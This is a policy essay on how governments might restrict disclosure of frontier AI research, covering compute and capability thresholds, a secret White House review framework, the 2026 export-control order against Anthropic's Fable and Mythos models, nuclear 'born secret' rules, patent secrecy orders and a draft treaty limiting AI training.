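A capability test comes closest to measuring the danger. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* defines frontier models as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day, and notes that this makes the term a moving benchmark. Nobody has to update a numerical threshold as the technology improves, and a laboratory cannot avoid the test by training a capable model with less computation.

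But test scores come too late for a developer to be sure, before a training run ends, whether the government will review its model, and De Mooy thinks developers should be able to predict this. The scores also depend on how hard the tester tries. A company that wants to stay outside the rule has a reason to test its model half-heartedly, so somebody else has to run the tests. Under a relative standard, a laboratory can also drop out of the definition because a rival released something better, although its own research is no less dangerous than before.

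It is also unclear how to apply a capability test to research. A better training method may exist for months before anyone uses it in a model that a regulator could test. If the restriction began only after the test, the developer could publish the method in the meantime.

The United States uses a capability test to decide which unreleased models fall under its 30-day previews. Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) told agencies to measure "advanced cyber capabilities" in a classified process, and the director of the NSA decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Under that wording, a model that excelled at biology but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify.

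De Mooy accepts that some technical detail should stay secret but thinks the threshold should be public. Export controls on encryption offer a precedent. For decades the government published the key lengths, in bits, at which its rules applied, but kept its assessment methods classified. Companies could work out their obligations without learning how the government judged the products. An AI equivalent might be a public list of hacking skills that trigger a review, with the test questions kept secret.

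### Designation by name

An official can also name a company or model without measuring it, as the Commerce Department did in June 2026 when it applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models. European law also lets the Commission designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, even if the model was trained with fewer than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the factors the Commission must consider, including the model's number of parameters, the quality or size of its training data, and the computation used to train it.

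A list of names is the easiest criterion to apply. Each listed company knows from the day it is designated that the rule binds it, and so does everyone else if the list is public. The list can include an efficient laboratory that no threshold would cover, or even one person. It can be short because there are few frontier developers.

Officials can only name organisations they have heard of, however, and they may name one for bad reasons. The Center for American Progress accepts that the government's action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate, but notes that the administration had been in a legal and political fight with the company since February. It wants any restriction on a model to come with public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. PYMNTS reported that Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the case-by-case approvals an "opaque,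 almost vibes-based system". De Mooy says the government should give a developer its reasons in writing, a way out of the restriction, and an appeal to a different authority.

### The unpublished White House framework

The review process that followed the executive order combines a capability test with considerable official discretion, and its text is secret. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises a government index of withheld records, which lists the text as a seven-page document titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" and dated July 31, 2026.

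Public knowledge of the framework's coverage comes from people who attended briefings. An August report, Axios' *Scoop* (2026), describes a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. It excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. It also seems unlikely to cover companies with less advanced systems. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models, so the exclusion of open models may not last.

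Very few people have read the document. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, but Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that these firms had not seen the details before the White House briefed them on August 4. Both could be right if the final text differed from the draft. Meta and Nvidia also attended the briefing, but *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) quoted a source as saying that only a handful of companies were in the room. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that attendees could not scan or photograph the text, so even they are largely relying on memory.

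Attempts to get the framework published have failed so far. Protect Democracy, an advocacy group, sued four government bodies on September 1, as it describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The first release ran to 132 pages, and Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all the useful content blacked out. On October 30 the government told the group that another 30 records, including the framework itself, were entirely exempt from disclosure. Twenty-eight of them are messages telling AI laboratories which "trusted partners" may use a covered model before its release. The government says it is withholding these messages because the names come from companies' confidential customer lists. The public therefore doesn't know exactly which developers the process covers or who the permitted recipients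 are.

More than 25 organisations from left and right have asked the White House to publish the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* that they object to the secrecy because it entrenches the biggest laboratories and leaves everyone else uninformed. A company that helped to edit the draft can plan its next model and release schedule around the review, while one that was not invited has to decide whether to volunteer for a process it has never seen. Nolan adds that customers may start to prefer closed models that look "government-approved", which would hurt open developers even though the framework places no demands on them.

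This complaint is strongest where it concerns the secrecy of the definition. Judged by California's standards, a secret definition gives most companies no early notice, and outsiders can't verify who it covers. The government maintains that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", which may be true of the test questions but is a weaker reason for hiding the threshold from the companies that have to meet it. The objection to being left out is less persuasive, because companies trying to catch up face fewer obligations, as Nolan notes, and the framework is voluntary, at least on paper. The Center for American Progress considers it voluntary in name only. If the government turned the framework into a binding disclosure restriction without publishing it, a company could break the rule without knowing that it applied.

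### Regulating the company or the model

Most of these tests identify a developer by a model it made. The Carnegie Endowment proposed regulating the developer as a whole instead. This suits a disclosure restriction because companies and their staff are the ones who publish research. A company may also use one unpublished training method in ten models, none of which crosses a threshold alone. If the rule applies to the company, a regulator can decide whether it may publish a finding without first determining which model the finding came from.

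Laws in California and New York already identify a frontier developer by the models it has trained. California's SB 53 covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model and has no provision for losing that status. A company that crossed the threshold once therefore seems to remain a frontier developer even if all its later models are small. This is helpful for a restriction on disclosure, because a laboratory keeps its expertise when it starts to build smaller models.

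Regulating the company also has drawbacks. Much of a large firm's research is harmless, and a rule triggered by the firm's size could delay its papers on weather forecasting along with those on training methods. The restriction would still need a narrow description of the information it covers. A company test can also miss a small firm with a dangerous model. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state might then need another law. Firms could also move sensitive research into a separate company, although the rule that adds up affiliates' revenue shows how a statute can prevent this.

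De Mooy points out that important capabilities increasingly come from several models working together with tools and shared memory, and that the company that assembles such a system may have trained none of them. Neither a compute threshold nor a test of a single model would identify that company. A company-based rule would identify it only if the rule's trigger included spending on assembling and running models as well as on training them.

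On balance, a restriction on research is better aimed at companies, and a rule about release at models. Compute is still useful as a first screen for companies, because it is the only one of the four tests that can be applied reliably before a model exists and without an official's judgement.

### Five actors under the four tests

The table applies each test to five possible holders of dual-use research, on the assumption that the rule should cover only research done at frontier developers, wherever they are. "Missed" means that the test leaves out a holder the rule should cover, and "wrongly included" means that it covers a holder the rule should not.

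| Actor | Compute above 10<sup>26</sup> | Compute plus $500 million revenue | Measured capability | Designation by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large closed laboratory | Included | Included | Included | Included if named |
| Chinese open-weight laboratory | Included if its training run is large enough; **missed** if it trains efficiently | **Missed** if either figure is too low | Included by a general test; **missed** by the White House framework | Included if named, but hard to enforce |
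| University group with an efficient training method | Outside | Outside | Outside, since it has a method and no frontier model | Outside; **wrongly included** if named |
| Start-up that fine-tunes | Unclear; **wrongly included** if the original developer's computation counts | Outside while its revenue is small | **Wrongly included** if it starts from a frontier model | Outside unless named |
| Departed employee | **Missed** | **Missed** | **Missed** | **Missed** unless named personally |

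The Chinese laboratory is the most serious omission among the organisations. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), thought the White House framework was "never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, because it relies on voluntary cooperation. A binding law would have a similar difficulty, because an American court would struggle to stop a laboratory in Beijing from publishing, even if the law's definition of a frontier developer included it.

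Suppose a start-up downloads an open-weight model that took 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and uses another 10<sup>20</sup> to adapt it for customer service. Under SB 53, the adapted model's total includes the original training run, so the model exceeds the threshold. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and the start-up itself has used less than a millionth of the total. It therefore probably falls outside this definition. A restriction should expressly count only the computation that a company itself performs or pays for.

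A former employee falls outside every numerical test because an individual has no training compute, revenue or benchmark score. The RAISE Act's definition of "person" includes individuals, but an individual must have trained a frontier model to be a frontier developer.

The university group would become a frontier developer under SB 53 only if it obtained enough chips to train a model above the threshold. In New York, it would be exempt even if it trained such a model, provided the work was academic research.

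## Export controls on AI models and research

American officials can use export control law to restrict one frontier developer without restricting others, and they did so in June 2026. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The rules apply to information as well as to physical goods such as chips and machine tools.

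### How export controls reach information

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the statutory definition of "technology" in export law as information, in tangible or intangible form, that is necessary for developing, producing or using a product, software or another technology. The definition covers both the blueprint for a controlled machine and an engineer's spoken explanation of how to build it.

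BIS keeps a list of controlled items, each with an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the recipient and the purpose. The State, Defense and Energy departments normally review licence applications too, according to S&P Global (2026).

Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, a San Francisco laboratory that explains a controlled method to a Chinese citizen in its office is treated as having exported it to China. The rule doesn't apply to releases to American citizens or lawful permanent residents.

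### The exclusions for published information and fundamental research

If these rules covered all technical information, a professor would need a licence to teach foreign students. Two exclusions prevent this.

The first exclusion covers published information. *§ 734.7 Published*, in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), excludes unclassified technology or software from the EAR once it is available to the public without restrictions on its further dissemination. Making it available in a library, at an open conference or on a public website is enough. The exclusion also covers a manuscript that an author sends to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers, provided the author intends the information to become public if the journal accepts it.

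As quoted by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the second exclusion covers technology or software that arises from fundamental research and is intended for publication. It goes back to the early 1980s, when officials worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology through open science, and some wanted controls on university research. A National Academy of Sciences panel concluded in 1982 that universities were responsible for very little of the leakage. President Reagan largely accepted this conclusion in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), signed in September 1985.

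NSDD-189 defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development, whose results companies usually keep to themselves. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and the government should classify federally funded work if national security requires controlling it. This left officials with few options for university research other than classifying it or leaving it unrestricted.

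The fundamental research exclusion matters most to a university before publication, when a group is still discussing its results. A question-and-answer supplement to the rules in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) states that a doctoral student could send a copy of the research abroad without a licence if the work qualified as fundamental research, but would otherwise need a licence or an exception. The exclusion doesn't cover controlled technology that someone else supplies for the research, so a controlled design that a company lends to a university remains controlled.

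Suppose that BIS added the tenfold cheaper training method to its list and required a licence for China. The laboratory that discovered it would then face these rules:

| What the laboratory does | Does it need a licence? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the method on a public website | No | The method is published |
| Sends a paper meant for publication to a reviewer in Beijing | No | Submission for publication is covered |
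| Emails the method privately to a company in Beijing | Yes | This is an ordinary export |
| Explains the secret method to a Chinese citizen on its staff in California | Yes | This is a deemed export |
| Explains it to a colleague who is a US permanent resident | No | The colleague is not a foreign person |

A university group with the same method could discuss it freely with a Chinese doctoral student, as long as the group intended to publish. The exclusions therefore exempt most academics and anyone who reads published work. But they depend on whether the research is open, not on who the author is, so a frontier developer could escape the control by publishing the method, which is what a disclosure restriction is meant to prevent.

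### The 2025 control on model weights

The Biden administration added AI models to the export control list in January 2025, in its last days. Its AI Diffusion Rule created a new classification, ECCN 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold that California and New York later adopted. Sending such weights abroad would have required a licence, with exceptions for companies based in closely allied countries.

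The rule exempted open weights, whose spread nobody can contain after publication, as Reddie notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open model, since a licence would do little to protect a capability that foreigners could already download. Oddly, a developer might still have needed permission to sell one copy of its weights to a German bank, but would not have needed it to give the same weights to the whole world.

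The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule. The weights entry stayed in the regulations until November 19, 2026, when BIS formally removed it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). So when officials wanted to restrict a model in June 2026, the control written for that purpose was not being enforced, and they used a different power.

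### The order to Anthropic

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners who would use it for cyber defence. Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had reported a jailbreak in Fable 5, meaning a way around its safeguards.

On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring two of its models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (*Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Bloomberg, republished by News Times, 2026). The requirement applied immediately and covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations (*US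 saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Reuters, published by Dawn, 2026).

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets BIS tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. BIS had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. They take effect without the public notice and comment that usually precede a regulation. Lutnick cited a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that the department had never used this section before. Lutnick also cited a regulation against diversion to military intelligence services in countries of concern, including China and Russia.

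Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. Checking their location would not have been enough, because the order also covered, for example, a French tourist in Chicago. Hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable, and an error could have brought criminal penalties. The order bound only Anthropic and did not, on its face, bar Americans from using the models, but they lost access too.

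The shutdown also affected users whom the government had no apparent reason to consider a threat. Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to models it was testing, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Legion, a California company that makes software for lawyers, had built its product on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers in Canada. On June 23 it asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order.

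### Partial authorisation and withdrawal

After two weeks of talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. BIS had evaluated the "diversion risks", and Anthropic no longer needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list included more than 100 American companies and government agencies. The authorisation, an early example of access for trusted partners only, also covered these institutions' foreign staff and Anthropic's own.

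Fable 5 stayed offline, although it was the version with more safeguards. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) took this as a sign that the government was still wary of making the underlying technology broadly available. On the same day, OpenAI, which had received no such letter, limited its new GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request.

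Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him confirming that exports and deemed exports of the models no longer required a licence. Fable became publicly available again the next day, with a new safeguard against the reported jailbreak. The safeguard also blocks harmless requests more often than before.

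Anthropic had meanwhile promised to give government officials expanded early access to models that advance national security capabilities, notify them of significant jailbreaks, and show them its reports on malicious users before publication. The order had restricted whom Anthropic could serve, but by the time it ended, the company had also taken on disclosure duties in all but legal form.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that developers now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the pathway in the June executive order. The order's 30-day preview is less voluntary if companies that decline it can expect an export control letter.

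### Whether access to a hosted model is an export

Fable's users never received its weights, its source code or a description of its design. They typed a question, and Anthropic's computers sent back an answer. Whether Lutnick had the power to stop this depends on whether it is an export.

BIS's past positions support the critics. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no code or controlled technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "potential access" to technology does not count as a release, because it does not reveal the technology. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

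The government could reply that a model reveals more through its answers than ordinary software does, because a rival can distil it into another model, as Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing. The *Harvard Law Review* essay counters by comparing model access to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. A skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct source code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code. It is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make model access a controlled release when the possibility of reconstruction does not make object code one.

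The comparison is good but not decisive. Distilling a model may cost less and be more useful than decompiling a program, and either way it transfers part of what makes the model valuable.

A better argument for the government is that if a model tells a foreign user how to make a controlled weapon component, the answer may be controlled technology, whoever or whatever produced it. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes this case and describes tests by the Law Reform Institute, which asked models from four American developers about several categories of military equipment. In at least one category, each model produced information that would probably be subject to arms export rules. The tests did not include building the equipment to check the answers.

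In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered this theory arguable and the order's legal framework "facially plausible". But the theory supports controlling dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted the models altogether. To justify the broader restriction, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest. Mayer Brown points out that the letter did not identify which controlled items the models were supposedly necessary for.

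The weights would have been the easiest legal target, since they are the technology itself. However, they never left Anthropic's servers, so an order covering them would have affected only the foreign employees who worked with them, and no customers. Rozenshtein notes that some of those employees might have been needed to fix the problem.

The order's geographic reach is also a difficulty, because the military-intelligence regulation names particular countries and the order covered foreigners from every country. The government's best defence is the practical point that a Russian agent can open an account in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the risk of diversion had some factual basis, given what the models could reportedly do, but finds no precedent for using that risk to require licences worldwide.

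BIS has since taken a more cautious approach to chips. Its November 2026 rule requires a licence to export advanced chips if the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to Chinese companies. The law firm Wiley Rein concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that the rule narrows the bureau's old position on remote access without overturning it. The requirement can also apply after the export, if a data centre only later starts to provide such power. The rule concerns chips and the computing power they supply, so it leaves open whether using a hosted model is an export.

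### Whether a widely released model is published

Even if access counts as an export, Anthropic could have argued that Fable was exempt as published software, since almost anyone could use it. The *Harvard Law Review* essay calls this a "plausible out". Mythos could not have qualified, because Anthropic had given it only to selected partners.

The argument looks weaker for Fable than for an open-weight model. The exclusion covers only software or technology that the public can obtain and pass on without restriction, and Fable's users could not obtain the model or pass it on. They could pass on its answers, but *Just Security* argues that an answer written for one person is not published just because anyone can use the model.

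Both sides also have trouble keeping their arguments consistent. If a user's access reveals nothing about the model, Anthropic didn't export the model, but it didn't publish it either. If access does reveal the model's technology, it is an export, but Anthropic can argue that it had published the technology by revealing it to the public in the same way. The government could still respond that the terms of use restrict what customers may do with the service. Anthropic needs to win only one of the two arguments, and the claim that access isn't an export is the better one.

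Lutnick withdrew the order before any court had settled either question. Legion had sued only a week earlier, and the withdrawal gave it most of what it had asked for.

### The government's reasons and its critics

The government argued that a foreign military intelligence service might use the models before anyone could stop it. Anthropic had held back an earlier version of Mythos because it could find software weaknesses. Fable used the same underlying model, so preventing misuse depended on its safeguards, and a company with close ties to Anthropic had reported a way around them. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model. By his account, Anthropic refused, and the government reluctantly issued the order as a last resort.

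Speed is the strongest argument for an "is informed" letter. If the danger was real, a public comment period would have left an attacker with access for months. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, and that such letters, unlike licences, do not need review by several departments. Within 18 days the government had also obtained an additional safeguard and a promise of earlier warning, and Fable was back in public use a day later.

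Anthropic disputed the government's account in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), describing the jailbreak as narrow and saying that other public models had the same abilities without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the government's standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in this view, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the government to lift the restrictions, and Anthropic later reported that the Commerce Department's testing centre agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were very strong. The government has not published its evaluation, so outsiders can't compare the two accounts properly.

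Other critics objected to the procedure, regardless of the danger. Frazier (2026), in *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, argued that rules should be knowable in advance and that the government should treat similar cases alike. If advanced hacking ability was the reason, other laboratories should have received letters too. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked about this in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They also asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 Act requires for controls on emerging technology. Kessler's answer about "is informed" letters does not fully address the process question, because Lutnick had also relied on the 2018 Act.

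The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), signed by five senators, added the strategic objection that customers who fear an American model may become unavailable overnight have a reason to choose a Chinese one. The senators noted that the share price of one blacklisted Chinese laboratory roughly doubled after the shutdown. The rise is suggestive, but it reflects investors' expectations rather than customers' decisions.

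Few critics denied that the government needs some power to stop a dangerous release. Anthropic itself said the government should have that power, under a statute with clear standards. The procedural criticism is persuasive even if the government was right about the jailbreak, because an emergency explains why officials acted before publishing a standard, but not why they still hadn't published one after the emergency ended.

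### From hosted models to research findings

Export law applies more clearly to a research finding than to a hosted model, because explaining a training method to a foreign engineer is plainly a release. An order to keep a method secret would also be much easier to obey, since the laboratory would have to check the nationality of only its own staff and collaborators, rather than millions of customers. But it might have to exclude foreign researchers from work they had started themselves.

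The department would first need a legal basis for controlling the method. Now that the entry for model weights is off the list, it is less clear which controlled item a training method would be "necessary" for. Mayer Brown mentions a holding category, 0Y521, where BIS can publish controls on newly identified items. Such an entry could apply to every company, and they would all at least know what the government was worried about.

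But the publication exclusion would still let the laboratory post the method online. The department has narrowed that exclusion before. It still controls some published encryption software, and controls on such software led to free-speech lawsuits in the 1990s. It also controls certain computer files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun. Similar wording for training methods would cover the laboratory's post, but it would also bind the university group. If the department limited the wording to frontier developers, the university group could still publish its version of the method, and people abroad could read it.

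### The H5N1 influenza papers

The Netherlands has already required an export licence for a scientific paper. By 2011, Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had separately made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in influenza research. Fouchier submitted a paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted one to *Nature*.

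In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals to publish the conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. The request was not binding, and the board reversed it in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The Dutch government, however, told Fouchier that sending his revised paper to *Science* would be an export of controlled technology under European Union rules on dual-use goods. Fouchier objected, but applied for a licence under protest in April and received it within days.

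European law also had exemptions for basic scientific research and for information in the public domain. A Dutch court held in 2013 that neither applied, because the work had a practical aim and the manuscript had not yet been published. The current American rule, by contrast, exempts manuscripts being submitted to a journal. An appeal court set the Dutch ruling aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, without deciding whether Fouchier had needed the licence.

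*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on May 2, 2012, seven weeks before Fouchier's appeared in *Science*. The two papers differed, so some details would have stayed secret if the Dutch government had refused Fouchier a licence. But the Dutch licence requirement applied to only one of the two teams that had shown the feat was possible.

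## Secrecy rules that bind everyone who holds the information

If the United States and the Netherlands had restricted the altered bird flu recipe itself, both teams would have had to keep it secret, and so would anyone who worked it out later. The United States has had a law of this kind for nuclear information since 1946. A narrower law lets officials order patent applicants to keep their inventions secret, and a draft treaty from 2025 would extend the approach to AI research worldwide.

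### Restricted Data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, and the 1954 Act that replaced it, put nuclear information in a legal category called Restricted Data. According to the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data*, the category covers all information about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy. It excludes only information that the government has declassified.

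People call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whereas most American secrets become secret only when an official decides that they should. A physicist who works out part of a bomb design at home therefore holds Restricted Data immediately.

*Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*, a history of the system, explains that Congress thought a new nuclear discovery might matter so much that control had to begin immediately. An early version of the 1946 bill would have left basic science free and restricted only the related technology, but a witness told the Senate that the two "run into one another in indescribable confusion". Congress gave up on separating them and controlled nearly everything.

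The Atomic Energy Act covers private work because it defines Restricted Data by subject, regardless of who produced or owns the information. The Act forbids passing Restricted Data to unauthorised people, but not producing it. In principle, researchers without a security clearance could lose the right to keep notes on their own discoveries. The Act's coverage of private work seldom mattered in the early years, when the government ran almost all nuclear research and owned nearly all the fissile material. Private companies do most frontier AI research, so a similar law for AI would apply mainly to people outside government.

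Officials have softened the doctrine in two ways. Under rules from 1998, only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy may determine that privately produced information is Restricted Data, and must do so personally and in writing. The secretary first did so in June 2001, for a laser method of separating isotopes. Researchers may also work openly on most new methods of isotope separation until a method shows "reasonable potential" to produce useful quantities of nuclear material. An AI law could similarly leave a training method unrestricted until a large experiment had confirmed its value, but by then the results of the small experiments that led to it might already be online.

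### Penalties and enforcement

Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, the punishment depends on the discloser's state of mind. Anyone who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or help a foreign nation can go to prison for life. Anyone who has "reason to believe" that the disclosure will have either effect faces up to ten years in prison and a $50,000 fine. Disclosing the data without such intent or reason to believe is not a crime under this section. Zhang and Henderson point out in *AI "Born Secret"?* that the attorney general can still ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

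The government has rarely prosecuted anyone under these rules. By about 2002 it had sued only one private party that refused to comply, *The Progressive* magazine in 1979. People usually agreed to its requests. In 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission objected to parts of the physicist Hans Bethe's article on the hydrogen bomb, and *Scientific American* deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed. In the 1960s, four companies stopped private research on uranium centrifuges at the Commission's request.

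These cases suggest that a rule binding everyone needs few prosecutions if the people who hold the information are few, known to the government and inclined to cooperate. They are weak evidence about a field with tens of thousands of researchers in many countries.

The Act may already bind AI developers. Zhang and Henderson argue that a model that gives instructions for a nuclear bomb could be communicating Restricted Data, even if it assembled them from public sources. A company that hosts a model can filter its answers, so perhaps only the answers would count as Restricted Data. But if anyone could extract the instructions from an open-weight model, the weights themselves might be Restricted Data as soon as training put the information in them. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds for this. They also doubt that restricting information is still the right approach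 if anyone with a chatbot can reconstruct it.

### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies to any technology, but only to inventions in patent applications. According to *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026), Patent Office staff compare each application with a secret list of sensitive subjects and send possible matches to a defence or other agency. If that agency finds that disclosure would harm national security, the office imposes a secrecy order and withholds the patent. The inventor and anyone else who knows of the invention must keep it secret. Violators risk fines, prison and the loss of the patent.

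The most recent list available in readable form dates from 1971. It includes chemical weapons, but also solar generators and inflatable boats, so an order could easily have surprised an inventor. In peacetime an order lasts a year, and the government can renew it indefinitely. An inventor can petition the office to lift it and then appeal to the secretary of commerce, but may not know what the objection is. An inventor can also claim compensation, although a congressional committee called that right "more illusory than real" in 1980. One reason, according to the patent attorney Hansen (2026) in *Your patent sucks*, is that an inventor who never got to sell the product has little evidence of what it was worth.

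Aftergood, in *Invention Secrecy Activity*, has collected the Patent Office's figures.

| Fiscal year | Orders in effect at year end | New orders | New orders on private inventors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5,915 | 45 | 21 |
| 2021 | 5,976 | 61 | 29 |
| 2022 | 6,057 | 87 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6,155 | 125 | 25 |
| 2024 | 6,471 | 356 | 0 |

Hansen reports 6,543 secrecy orders in effect for fiscal 2025 and 18 on private inventors. New orders rose almost eightfold between 2020 and 2024, but the Navy and Air Force sponsored 79% of the new orders in 2024. Of the 674 new orders over the five years, 76 (about 11%) went to private inventors, and the NSA sponsored only two.

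A frontier developer could easily avoid this law. If the laboratory with the tenfold cheaper training method kept it as a trade secret, the laboratory would never apply for a patent, and the Patent Office would never see the method. If the laboratory wanted both publicity and a patent, it could publish first and apply within a year. Nestor argues that a patent reform that took effect in 2013 weakened secrecy orders by widening the exceptions that let inventors publish before applying, because an order does little good after publication. An order also attaches to a particular application. A university group that found the same method independently would have no way of knowing the order existed.

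### A treaty to stop the research itself

Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, fear that AI much more capable than humans would lead to human extinction. Their draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a coalition to prevent anyone from building such AI. The treaty addresses that danger more than misuse, but it contains the most detailed existing plan for restricting everyone's AI research.

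Nobody in a member country could train a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is a hundredth of the threshold in California's law, and less than DeepSeek used for its R1 model (about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup>). A training run between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Further training of an existing model would be limited to 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

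To make these limits enforceable, the treaty would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s at full rated speed perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. They would reach 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about a week but need two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup>, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

Article VIII restricts four kinds of research:

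- training methods that would make general-purpose AI significantly more capable, or dramatically reduce the computation it needs
- ways of spreading training across many sites, or otherwise evading the limits
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The tenfold cheaper training method clearly belongs to the first group. A division of the coalition's technical body would classify each restricted activity as "controlled", meaning governments would have to monitor it, or "banned". Nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish banned research. This ban goes further than the Atomic Energy Act, which lets people make a discovery but forbids them to share it. Researchers who made a banned discovery by accident would report it through a secure national channel.

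Article IX deals with verification. Each country would have an agency that kept in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and penalised violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted work, track their employment, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Inspectors would also examine the code used in medium-sized training runs, where an unfamiliar technique would suggest forbidden research. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and, if necessary, asylum.

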